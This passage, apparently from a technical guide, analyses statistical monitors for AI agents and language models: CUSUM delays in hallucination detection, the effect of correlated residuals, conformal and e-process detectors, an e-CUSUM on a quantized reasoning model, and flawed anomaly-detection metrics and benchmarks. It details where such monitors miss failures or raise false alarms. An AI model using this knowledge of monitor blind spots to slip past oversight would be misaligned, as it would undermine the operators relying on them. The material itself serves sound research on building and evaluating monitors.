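The recurrent CUSUM has a delay of 11.5 tokens, about nine times longer. Itkin traces most of the gap, a factor of 4.5, to the score. For a CUSUM on an arbitrary score, the divergence in Lorden's formula is replaced by the information the score carries. The network's log-odds carry only 0.78 nats per token, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the strong correlation between successive scores, for which no exact formula exists over such short spans.

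Attempts to raise the 0.78 nats mostly failed. Rescaling the network's confidence cannot change that figure, and the best reshaping of the scores added 12%. Itkin also had the generating model answer each question five more times and measured how far those answers contradicted the original. These measurements added information to the features, but the retrained detector was no better.

Whether 1.3 tokens is a true floor is doubtful, since several of the assumptions behind it fail on these data:

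- Lorden's change is permanent, whereas an average hallucinated span lasts about 11 tokens. By Itkin's own model only a third of spans are longer than that, so an alarm with a delay of 11.5 tokens often comes after the span has ended.
- The bound treats tokens as independent within each state. Several of the features are computed over a window of tokens, so neighbouring tokens repeat some of the same evidence. Itkin acknowledges that this makes the floor too low.
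- The divergence is an estimate. A second method that does not assume normal distributions gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both are averages, which a few very distinctive tokens can dominate. If all 3.5 nats came from a shift in one normal quantity, a classifier would reach an AUROC of about 0.97 on single tokens, and the recurrent network reached 0.785.
- The formula is exact only as ARL0 goes to infinity. In the normal example it was off by more than three steps at an ARL0 of 938, and here the whole floor is 1.3. Lorden's measure also counts the onset token as the first step of the delay, and Itkin's does not.

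These errors could make the floor too high or too low, and Itkin recommends reading it as an order of magnitude. Even as an order of magnitude, it isn't comparable with the 11.5-token figure, because Lorden's bound applies to a rule that keeps running until it detects the change, and the 11.5 excludes three-quarters of the onsets. The delay of 56 to 66 tokens is more comparable, and it is more than forty times the floor.

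Every detector in the study learned from labelled hallucinations as well as faithful text. Even the CUSUM with normal distributions used the hallucinations to estimate $f_1$. A residual-based monitor, which learns from faithful text alone, would have to guess which direction the features move and by how much, so it would probably be even slower on the same features.

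## When successive residuals are not independent

The run lengths quoted for control charts assume that each healthy residual is an independent draw. Forecasting should make this roughly true. If a forecast used all the relevant past information, its residuals would average zero regardless of what came before, and a high residual would not help predict the next one.

The forecasters in these monitors are much smaller than the models they watch and fail to predict much of their behaviour. Suppose the invoice agent reaches a batch of handwritten invoices, and its token entropy stays high until the batch is finished. A forecaster with no information about handwriting predicts too low a value at every step, so successive residuals are correlated. The monitor can also create correlation. If it averages a quantity over the last ten steps, neighbouring averages share nine steps and have a correlation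 of 0.9 even if the steps are independent. The log-odds in Itkin's hallucination study had an even higher correlation of 0.94.

### What correlation does to a CUSUM

The usual model for such residuals is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

$$r_t = \phi\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each residual keeps a share $\phi$ of the previous one and adds an independent disturbance $\varepsilon_t$. Residuals that lie $j$ steps apart have a correlation of $\phi^j$. If each residual has variance 1, the variance of a long sum is

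$$\text{Var}(r_1 + \dots + r_n) \approx n\,(1 + 2\phi + 2\phi^2 + \dots) = n\,\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

The sum of $n$ independent residuals with unit variance has variance $n$. If the residuals still have unit variance but follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$, the variance of the sum is about $nv$ for large $n$, where $v = (1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ is the long-run variance. This factor is 3 at $\phi = 0.5$ and 19 at $\phi = 0.9$. The distribution of individual residuals is unchanged, so a histogram of healthy data doesn't reveal the correlation.

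A CUSUM works on sums, so it takes the full force of this. Siegmund's approximation for the upward chart becomes

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{v\,(e^{2kb/v} - 2kb/v - 1)}{2k^2}$$

The exponent in the ARL0 formula is divided by the long-run variance. With $k = 0.5$, raising the threshold by 1 therefore multiplies the ARL0 by about 2.7 for independent data, but only by about 1.4 at $\phi = 0.5$. The allowance for overshoot also grows because high residuals come in runs, and by a rough calculation $b$ is $h + 4$ instead of $h + 1.166$. With $h = 5$, the ARL0 falls from 938 steps to about 100, and the share of healthy 120-step episodes with a false alarm rises from 12% to about 70%. The operator can restore the old ARL0 by raising the threshold to about 11, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 25 steps to detect instead of 10.

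*EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) computed run lengths numerically for an AR(1) process with added measurement noise, and likewise found that correlation can change them significantly. Negative correlation makes false alarms rarer, but it is less likely in telemetry than positive correlation.

In *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, Wieringa (1998) calculated that a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations of the data themselves has a longer ARL0 on correlated data than on independent data. Each healthy step still has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, but the steps that do are clustered, which leaves longer gaps between clusters. Raghav offered the same clustering to explain why fewer benign episodes contained an alarm than independence predicts.

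The result holds only if the limits are set from the standard deviation of the residuals. The standard deviation of the disturbances $\varepsilon_t$ is smaller, at $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$ times that of the residuals. If an operator used it to set three-standard-deviation limits at $\phi = 0.9$, the limits would be at only 1.3 standard deviations of the residuals, and 19% of healthy steps would fall outside them.

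### Charting what a time-series model leaves over

The classical remedy is to remove the correlation first. Lazariv, Schmid and Zabolotska (2012), in *On Control Charts for Monitoring the Variance of a Time Series*, credit it to Alwan and Roberts, who showed in 1988 that charts for independent data cannot simply be applied to time series. They proposed fitting a time-series model and charting its residuals. A monitor whose residuals are already the errors of a forecast needs a second, simpler forecast on top. For an AR(1) process the corrected residual is

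$$e_t = r_t - \phi\, r_{t-1}$$

On healthy data $e_t$ is just the disturbance $\varepsilon_t$, so the standard tables apply again.

The cost appears after a failure. Suppose that from step $T$ onwards the mean of $r_t$ is higher by $\delta$. At step $T$ itself, $r_T$ has moved and $r_{T-1}$ has not, so the corrected residual moves by the full $\delta$. One step later both have moved, and the forecast has absorbed most of the change:

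$$\delta - \phi\,\delta = (1-\phi)\,\delta$$

Dividing these shifts by the standard deviation of the disturbances, $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$, puts them in the same units as a chart's limits. The first corrected residual shifts by $\delta/\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$ standard deviations, and every later one by $\delta\sqrt{(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)}$. At $\phi = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1$ these are 2.3 and 0.23. A Shewhart chart on the corrected residuals has a 24% chance of signalling on the first one. If it doesn't, it needs about 290 more steps on average, only about a fifth fewer than the 370 between false alarms.

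Wieringa's modified chart adds $\phi\hat\mu_t$ to each corrected residual, where $\hat\mu_t$ is an exponentially weighted moving average of the data. After a shift, this average moves towards the new level, and the added term gradually restores the part of the shift that the forecast removed from the residual. The last column of the table gives Wieringa's simulated run lengths for this chart with a smoothing weight of 0.05. The column before it gives run lengths for the ordinary residual chart, calculated from Wieringa's formula.

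| Shift, in standard deviations of the data | Shewhart chart, independent data | Residual chart, φ = 0.9 | Modified residual chart, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARL0) | 370 | 370 | 367 |
| 1 | 44 | 223 | 67 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The residual chart catches 94% of shifts of two standard deviations immediately but takes more than 170 further steps, on average, to catch the rest, which brings the overall average to 11 steps. The modified chart has a drawback too, since its values are still slightly correlated and Wieringa had to adjust the limits ad hoc to reach the intended ARL0.

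Some of the loss cannot be recovered. After the first step, each corrected residual carries $\delta^2(1-\phi)/(2(1+\phi))$ nats of evidence, compared with $\delta^2/2$ for independent data. The evidence per step shrinks by exactly the factor by which the long-run variance grew, to a third at $\phi = 0.5$ and a nineteenth at $\phi = 0.9$. An operator can still add up the remaining evidence properly. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, point out that if $\phi$ is known and a failure adds a constant amount at every step, the problem reduces to the one for independent data, and a CUSUM on the corrected residuals is optimal by Lorden's measure. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.23, with the same ARL0 of 370, would take about 84 steps even without the extra evidence from the first residual. An EWMA on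 uncorrected data may also do well, since *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found its ability to detect shifts quite robust to correlation.

All this supposes that $\phi$ is known. If the true value is $\phi$ and the operator fits $\hat\phi$, the corrected residual still contains a piece of the previous one:

$$e_t = (\phi - \hat\phi)\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If the true value of $\phi$ is 0.9 and the fitted value is 0.8, successive corrected residuals have a correlation of only 0.14, which an operator might well dismiss. But the correlation shrinks by only a tenth with each further step, so the long-run variance is 3.8 times what it would be under independence. This is worse for a CUSUM than leaving an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.5$ uncorrected. Checking only the correlation between successive residuals is not enough, and the operator should also compare the variance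 of sums over, say, 50 steps with 50 times the variance of single steps.

An AR(1) model may also be the wrong kind of model. If some months of invoices are harder than others, a hard month raises the entropy of all 120 steps in the episode. The resulting correlation between steps does not fade as they get further apart, so no choice of $\phi$ removes it.

### Limits from resampled blocks

An operator can also leave the correlation in and set limits that allow for it. Lazariv and colleagues note that no explicit formulas for the ARL exist once the data are dependent, so practitioners set limits by simulation. Like Chatterjee and Qiu's method, a block bootstrap adjusts the threshold by simulation, but it draws overlapping blocks of consecutive values from the healthy record, rather than single values, and joins them into long artificial streams. This preserves the order within each block and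 therefore most of the correlation.

Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, calibrated a CUSUM in this way for the observatories that count sunspots. Their data are strongly correlated, partly because a sunspot can last for months and partly because they smoothed each series, over a year to find slow drifts and over 27 days to find jumps. They used blocks of 54 days, or two rotations of the sun. Blocks that are too short break up the correlation, but long blocks are too few to represent the mean and variance well.

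An ARL0 of 200 required a threshold of 19 for the yearly series and 13 for the 27-day series. For independent normal data with the same allowances, Siegmund's approximation gives thresholds of about 2.9 and 3.1. With limits from a textbook table, the charts would have been in alarm almost all the time.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it gives an approximation rather than a bound. It works if the healthy record is stationary, much longer than a block, and actually healthy. Mathieu and colleagues had no observatories known to be stable, so they grouped the stations by how closely each followed the network median, kept the better group (119 of 278 for the yearly series), and removed values more than one standard deviation from that group's average. Removing extremes from a healthy record tends to lower the threshold, though they report similar results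 with a cut at two standard deviations.

For an agent, the natural block to resample is a whole episode, which also preserves the difference between hard and easy months. But if the chart restarts with every episode, resampling 100 healthy episodes only reproduces the same 100 maxima, and the bootstrap adds nothing to the conformal rule. The bootstrap is more useful for streams that run for weeks without a restart. Even there, no resampled block can contain a worse stretch than the healthy record does, and an estimate of an ARL0 far longer than the record is an extrapolation.

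### Conformal test martingales

A different approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a capital of 1. It computes a conformal p-value for each new observation, this time by ranking it among all the observations so far, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor multiplies its capital by $f(p)$, where $f$ is any nonnegative function that averages 1 over that range. One choice is

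$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the capital by 3.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. On exchangeable data the bets are fair. The expected capital after the next bet equals the present capital, which is what makes the sequence a martingale. Ville's inequality then limits how often luck alone can make the monitor rich:

$$\Pr(\text{the capital ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

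With the threshold at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator checks it. Four p-values of 0.02 in a row would raise the capital from 1 to above the threshold.

But an agent's steps aren't exchangeable, so the capital can grow even while the agent is healthy. The monitor would have made no mistake, since it tests exchangeability and the data violate it, but the operator would have a useless alarm. Whole episodes are again the better unit, with one score and one p-value each. (Weighted versions exist for inputs that change over time.)

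With the betting function above, the capital also typically shrinks by about 18% per observation on healthy data. After 50 healthy episodes it is around 1/15,000, and it would first have to recover that loss after a failure. The new scores after a change also join the ranking, so later ones gradually stop looking unusual.

### E-processes and e-detectors

An e-process generalises this capital. It is a nonnegative quantity $E_t$ computed from the data up to step $t$. If the system is healthy, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever step an operator decides to stop. Ville's bound still holds. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses e-processes to detect changes without assuming that the data are independent or that every healthy observation has the same distribution.

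The simplest construction multiplies nonnegative factors $L_t$, one per step. In place of independence, it requires that at every healthy step

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t \mid \text{everything observed before step } t] \le 1$$

Suppose the anomaly score $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the operator believes that its healthy average is at most $\mu_0$. A suitable factor is $L_t = 1 + \lambda(a_t - \mu_0)$, where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the bet. The condition becomes

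$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid \text{everything observed before step } t] \le \mu_0$$

The spread and shape of the scores may depend on the past in any way, and their expected value may also depend on it, provided it never exceeds $\mu_0$. This condition is much weaker than independence, but correlated scores can easily violate it. In an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.5$, a healthy residual of 2 raises the expected value of the next one to 1. A long-run average of zero is not enough, because the condition must hold after every possible history.

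An operator can meet the condition by using a forecast that leaves no predictable upward error in any healthy state, or by setting $\mu_0$ to the highest expected score that any healthy state can produce. With the second method, a failure that raises the expected score but leaves it below $\mu_0$ goes unnoticed.

To avoid carrying old losses, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every step, as Lorden did with one-sided tests. Their e-detectors combine the values of these processes, either by taking the largest, which again gives a CUSUM, or by adding them up, which gives a rule named after Shiryaev and Roberts. With factors of the kind above, neither needs to store the separate processes:

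$$M^{\text{CU}}_t = L_t \cdot \max(M^{\text{CU}}_{t-1},\, 1), \qquad M^{\text{SR}}_t = L_t \cdot (M^{\text{SR}}_{t-1} + 1)$$

The proof that they control false alarms is short. Each new process puts in a stake of 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 when the monitor stops. If it stops at step $\tau$, $\tau$ processes have started, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

If we stop when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, the left side is at least $1/\alpha$, so the average run length is too. This bound holds for any $\alpha$, not only in the limit of rare false alarms, and does not require simulation.

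The same inequality also bounds the false-alarm rate per episode. If the monitor stops at the alarm or at step $n$, whichever comes first, the expected value of $M$ when it stops is at most $n$, so the chance of a false alarm within $n$ steps is at most $n\alpha$. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% over 120 steps, the threshold has to be 12,000, compared with 100 for a single e-process that starts with the episode.

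To see which of them detects the invoice failure first, suppose the score is 0.2 on healthy steps and 0.9 from step 83 onwards, with $\mu_0 = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Each healthy step then multiplies the capital by 0.95, and each failed step multiplies it by 1.3.

| Rule | Threshold for at most 1% of healthy episodes | Failed steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One e-process from step 1 | 100 | 34 |
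| CUSUM e-detector | 12,000 | 36 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector | 12,000 | 24 |

The single e-process has lost 98.5% of its value by step 83, which cancels most of the advantage of its low threshold. It would do better if the failure came early in the episode. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule always signals at least as soon as the CUSUM with the same threshold, because a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Shin and colleagues recommend it when no sample of healthy data is good enough to justify a lower threshold for the CUSUM. All three rules are slow to detect such an obvious failure because they limit false alarms for every healthy process that meets the condition, including far noisier ones than this.

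Shin and colleagues tested the method on the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the expected difference before the change was −1 or lower. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. The example suits the method because the results vary from season to season and no obvious model fits them, but the shift was also large and lasted for years.

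### An e-CUSUM on a reasoning model

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of monitor on language-model output in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. They used a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes out its working before it answers. It attempted 100 grade-school mathematics problems, once at 16-bit precision and once quantized, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Quantization makes such a model cheaper to run but more likely to go wrong partway through its working.

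An obvious quantity to monitor is the log-probability of each token the model picks. Its expected value is minus the entropy $H_t$ of the model's distribution at that step, so the difference

$$D_t = \log p(w_t) + H_t$$

averages zero, and its running sum is a martingale. Ettifouri and colleagues object that it averages zero whether the text is good or bad, since the model always samples from its own distribution. If the model gets stuck repeating a sentence, each token has a probability near 1 and the entropy is near 0, so $D_t$ is close to zero throughout the loop.

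Their own score adds a term for repetition:

$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ measures how much of the recent text consists of recurring word sequences, and $u_t$ measures how far entropy has jumped above its recent level. Both monitors were tested on synthetic token streams, 100 of each kind. The log-probability monitor raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams and on only 42% of confident loops. The new monitor raised no alarms on healthy streams and caught every loop.

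The argument about $D_t$ is sound, but it is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle that token log-probability is the wrong observable. The monitor misses the loop because it subtracts the model's own expectation. A residual-based monitor instead subtracts what is normal on healthy runs, so a long stretch with almost no entropy would give a large residual. The synthetic streams also favour a score with a repetition term, because they include loops built to trigger that term. Ettifouri and colleagues present the test as a check of the mechanism and report no results for the log-probability monitor on real text.

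On real text, everything depended on the baseline. The detector is a CUSUM on the logarithm of the betting factor:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log(1 + \lambda(a_t - \mu_0))\big)$$

In the first run $\mu_0$ was 0.15, although the average score on healthy text was 0.23. The sum therefore drifted upwards on nearly every text, and the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of them. In a later run $\mu_0$ was 0.41, the 90th percentile of the healthy scores. On the quantized model, 61% of alarms fell on bad texts, and the detector caught 46% of the bad texts; on the 16-bit model the figures were 57% and 56%. Bad texts made up 38% of the total, so the alarms were somewhat informative. The detector raised false alarms on about 20% of healthy texts, against a nominal 5%.

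One reason for the gap is the reset at zero, which raises the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Without the reset, the product of the betting factors is an e-process, and Ville's inequality would keep false alarms to at most 5% of texts if the condition on the expected score held. Suppose the capital is 1 and the next factor is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The bet is fair, but the reset raises 0.8 to 1, so the expected capital is 1.1. Because the reset cancels any loss below 1, the capital will reach almost any threshold if the monitor runs for long enough.

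Only the weaker guarantee of an e-detector still holds. A nominal rate of 5% corresponds to a threshold of 20, which for a CUSUM guarantees an average run length of at least 20 tokens. The texts averaged about 1,000 tokens, so this guarantee is useless here. To hold false alarms to 5% over the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the threshold would have to be 40,960. This would raise the log threshold from 3.0 to 10.6, so the detector would need about three and a half times as much evidence before each alarm.

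The condition itself probably also fails, and a higher threshold would not fix that. The repetition term covers a sliding window, so a high score is usually followed by another. A correct solution that writes out the same equation several times can keep its expected score above 0.41 for many tokens, even though 90% of healthy tokens score below that level. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the reset. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore treat the 20% as a measured property of their detector on these texts, and suggest e-detectors as a way to get a formal guarantee. The measurement may be optimistic, because they did not strictly separate the texts used to set the baseline from those used to test it.

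## How detectors are scored, and where the scores mislead

Ettifouri and colleagues reported their detector's false-alarm rate, one healthy text in five, along with its detection rate. Many papers on anomaly detection give only an F1 score or an AUROC, and either can be high for a detector whose alarms are useless. For years, the standard scoring rule for time series scored random alarms higher than trained networks.

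### The same monitor on different test sets

The monitor in the base-rate example detects 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode. The table shows its scores on test sets with different shares of failures, next to the F1 of a rule that flags every episode.

| Failures in the test set | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
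| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.002 |

An operator can use the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to recompute the first two columns for any share of failures, but can't do this with an F1 score alone.

AUROC does not depend on the share of failures, but it is a poor measure of performance at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 8% of healthy invoice episodes contain handwritten invoices and score higher than every failure, while the other 92% score lower than every failure. The AUROC is then 0.92. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold lies among the handwritten episodes, so the monitor detects no failures. The monitor in the earlier example with normally distributed scores also had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detects 37% of failures at the same false-alarm rate.

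When anomalies are rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still raise mostly false alarms. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran six standard detectors on 250 series in which typically only 0.34% of points were anomalous. The best AUROC on each series had a median of 0.99, but the best area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates, had a median of 0.51. A detector that flags every anomalous point and 1% of normal ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99, but if 0.34% of points are anomalous, three-quarters of its alarms are false.

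### Point adjustment

Anomalies in time series often last for hundreds of points. In 2018 Haowen Xu and colleagues (not the Xu of FAIL-Detect) introduced a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, the rule counts every point in that segment as detected and then computes F1 as usual. The rationale is that an operator needs only one alert to act.

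Now take a detector that ignores the data and flags each point with a probability of 2%. It hits a segment of 100 points at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

After adjustment its recall is therefore 87%. If 5% of all points are anomalous, its precision is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.87}{0.05 \times 0.87 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.70$$

and its F1 is 0.77. Without adjustment, its recall is 2%, its precision 5% and its F1 0.03. Longer segments inflate the score further: with 1,000 points per segment, flagging 0.5% of points at random gives an adjusted F1 of 0.95.

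Precision is inflated because one lucky alarm in a 100-point segment counts as 100 correct ones, while a false alarm counts as one error. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) proposes counting each segment once, however long it is. In 10,000 points with five anomalous segments, the random detector would then have about 4 hits and 190 false alarms, for a precision of about 2%.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared random scores with seven published deep detectors on the five most widely used data sets, using the best published or reproduced result for each detector. They also tested the size of the raw input as an anomaly score, with no model.

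| Data set | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best of seven detectors, adjusted F1 | Random scores, plain F1 | Best of seven detectors, plain F1 | Raw input, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| MSL (Curiosity rover) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
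| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

With adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five data sets. The exception is SMD, whose anomalous segments average only 90 points. Without adjustment, random scores do about as well as flagging every point, and the best detector does hardly better on the rover data.

An untrained network did about as well as the raw input. Its weights are close to zero, so it reconstructs everything as roughly zero, and its reconstruction error is just the size of the input, which is enough to find spikes. Only one of the seven detectors, a graph-based network called GDN, beat both of these baselines on more than one data set, but not on the rover data. Kim and colleagues propose that any new detector should at least beat an untrained network.

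Plain F1 can underrate a detector, because annotators often mark a whole period as anomalous when parts of it look normal. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest counting all of a segment's points as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of them, and averaging the F1 over all values of K. On the water-treatment data, this average is 0.88 for a trained autoencoder and 0.41 for random scores. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* (Bhattacharya et al., 2024) notes that researchers still used the old adjustment rule for time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of series.

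Mixing units can produce the same distortion when researchers evaluate an agent monitor. They might count a failed episode as detected if it triggers at least one alarm, but report false alarms per step. A monitor that raises alarms at random on 1% of steps would then detect 70% of failed 120-step episodes with an apparent false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also raise a false alarm in 70% of successful episodes of the same length.

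### The metrics that replaced it

Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 metrics. Lyu tested eleven of the replacements on detectors with no skill, such as random noise and random walks, and counted how often one of these reached 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random attempt did so on at most 11% of the 250 series, whichever metric was used. The best of 41 attempts did so much more often with some metrics:

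| Metric | Typical score of one random attempt | Series where one attempt reaches 90% of the best detector | Series where the best of 41 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, and it barely penalised alarms misplaced by four times the anomaly's length. The two VUS metrics add a buffer around each labelled anomaly, give partial credit inside the buffer, and average the results over different buffer widths. VUS-ROC works like AUROC, and VUS-PR works like the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scores do badly on VUS-PR because their precision stays close to the share of the data that is anomalous.

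Lyu blames the habit of running a method with many random seeds and publishing the best result. The figures for 41 attempts overstate that risk, because Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picks one seed for a whole benchmark gains much less, because good and bad luck average out across the series. VUS-PR also did worse on another benchmark, from the company Numenta, where the best of 41 random attempts matched the real detectors on a quarter of the series.

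The buffer raises the score that random detectors get from VUS-ROC, from 0.50 to about 0.60 in Lyu's data. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from the study of clustering, which rescales a score $V$ so that chance gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

$$\frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

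If random detectors average 0.60, the correction changes a VUS-ROC of 0.80 to 0.50. Corrected scores are easier to read, but an operator still can't derive a false-alarm rate from them.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

A fair metric does not help if the test data are too easy or mislabeled. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examines the most popular collections, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and the laboratory that recorded the SMD server data, and recommends abandoning all four.

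Many of the anomalies are trivial to find. Wu and Keogh call a series trivial if one line of basic code, with no call to a learning algorithm, separates its anomalies from the rest. For 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, comparing each jump in the value with a constant or with the size of recent jumps was enough. They used the labels to choose the constants separately for each series, so nobody could deploy these one-liners as detectors. The one-liners still show that success on such series is not evidence for a complicated model.

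The NASA collection contains the recordings that Hundman and colleagues used. Wu and Keogh consider only perhaps 10% of it even mildly challenging. In about half of the cases, the anomaly changes the value by orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal freezes, which a rule can detect by looking for three equal values in a row. A frozen signal can stay within its normal range, so it counts as contextual, but a detector needs to remember only three points to find it. This weakens the earlier inference that the LSTM found some 30 of the 105 spacecraft anomalies because of its memory.

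Wrong labels also penalise good detectors. One rover channel freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that flagged only those seven would score zero.

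The datasets have two other flaws. In some NASA series, one long anomaly makes up more than half of the test data. Many Yahoo anomalies come near the end of the series, probably because recording stops when a system breaks down, so a rule that flags the last point would often be right.

Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with 250 series that each contain exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to output the most suspicious location in each series. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, but the archive can't measure false alarms because the detector never has to determine whether there is an anomaly. Wu and Keogh say this ability needs a separate evaluation.

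### Simple and deep detectors

Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with forceful, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperforms much simpler methods. In one of their examples, Hundman and colleagues' detector and an older method both found an abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. When Wu and Keogh added noise, only the older method still gave the abnormal heartbeat its highest score. The comparison used a single series, so it proves little.

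Liu and Paparrizos released a broader test, TSB-AD, in 2024. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,070 curated series from 40 sources, with separate lists for tuning and final evaluation. The test series that track a single quantity average about 52,000 steps, with 4.5% of steps anomalous, according to *PaAno+* (2026). The main metric is VUS-PR. Liu and Paparrizos found that simple and statistical methods often outperformed elaborate neural networks, though neural networks did comparatively well on series that track many quantities.

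Other comparisons give similar results. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses the absolute value of the input as a baseline, as Kim and colleagues did, and finds that it already scores high. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues for linear models whose weights can be solved for exactly, but acknowledges that some problems may need a deep network.

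Researchers who build deep detectors have largely responded by accepting the stricter test and trying new models on it. *PaAno* (2026), which learns representations of short stretches of a series, drops point adjustment and reports results on TSB-AD. *No Scale Left Behind* reports results on the same benchmark for an autoencoder that works at several time scales. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) argues that existing autoencoders can do better if researchers change how they place windows over the series at test time. These papers accept that the old scores were inflated but dispute that deep models inherently perform worse.

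*A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) provides contrary evidence, reporting an F1 of 0.74 for an LSTM on cloud-server data and 0.41 for a classical seasonal forecaster. However, the data come from the Numenta collection, so both scores depend partly on labels that Wu and Keogh dispute.

No type of detector performs best on every data set. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos warn in *TSB-AutoAD* that a model that performs well on one data set may fail on another, and *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) finds the same view in several surveys. Rankings also depend on the metric. In Lyu's test, the six detectors ranked in a broadly similar order under most metrics, but the top detector changed with the metric on a majority of series.

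The results apply only loosely to agents. The series in TSB-AD come from sources such as servers, spacecraft and medical sensors, and the evaluation is offline. *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, which follows the benchmark's protocol, scales each series by its mean and standard deviation over the whole recording, including data that a live monitor would not yet have. An operator would do best to start with a simple detector and replace it only if a network performs better on the operator's own episodes.

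### How to test a monitor

Suppose the company wants to compare two monitors for its invoice agent. It divides its recorded episodes into sets for training, setting thresholds and testing, and settles everything, including the telemetry, scoring and threshold, before it opens the test set. Kim and colleagues set every threshold in their comparison to the value with the best F1 on the test data, which was customary in the field but isn't possible in operation. If the company put the threshold just above the highest score among 100 healthy test episodes, the test would show no false alarms. But each new healthy episode would still have a 1/101 chance of exceeding that threshold, which would cause about 99 false alarms a day.

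Both monitors need the same target false-alarm rate. The monitor with normally distributed scores detects 37% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 64% at 5%. A rival that detects 60% at 5% is worse, although 60% looks better than 37%. The rates on the test set will differ somewhat from the target by chance, so the company should publish them next to the detection rates. It should also include some trivial competitors:

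- random alarms at the same false-alarm rate
- the size of the raw telemetry, without a model
- the number of steps so far, in case failed episodes simply run longer
- an untrained copy of each network

If training a network depends on a random seed, the company reports every seed it tried.

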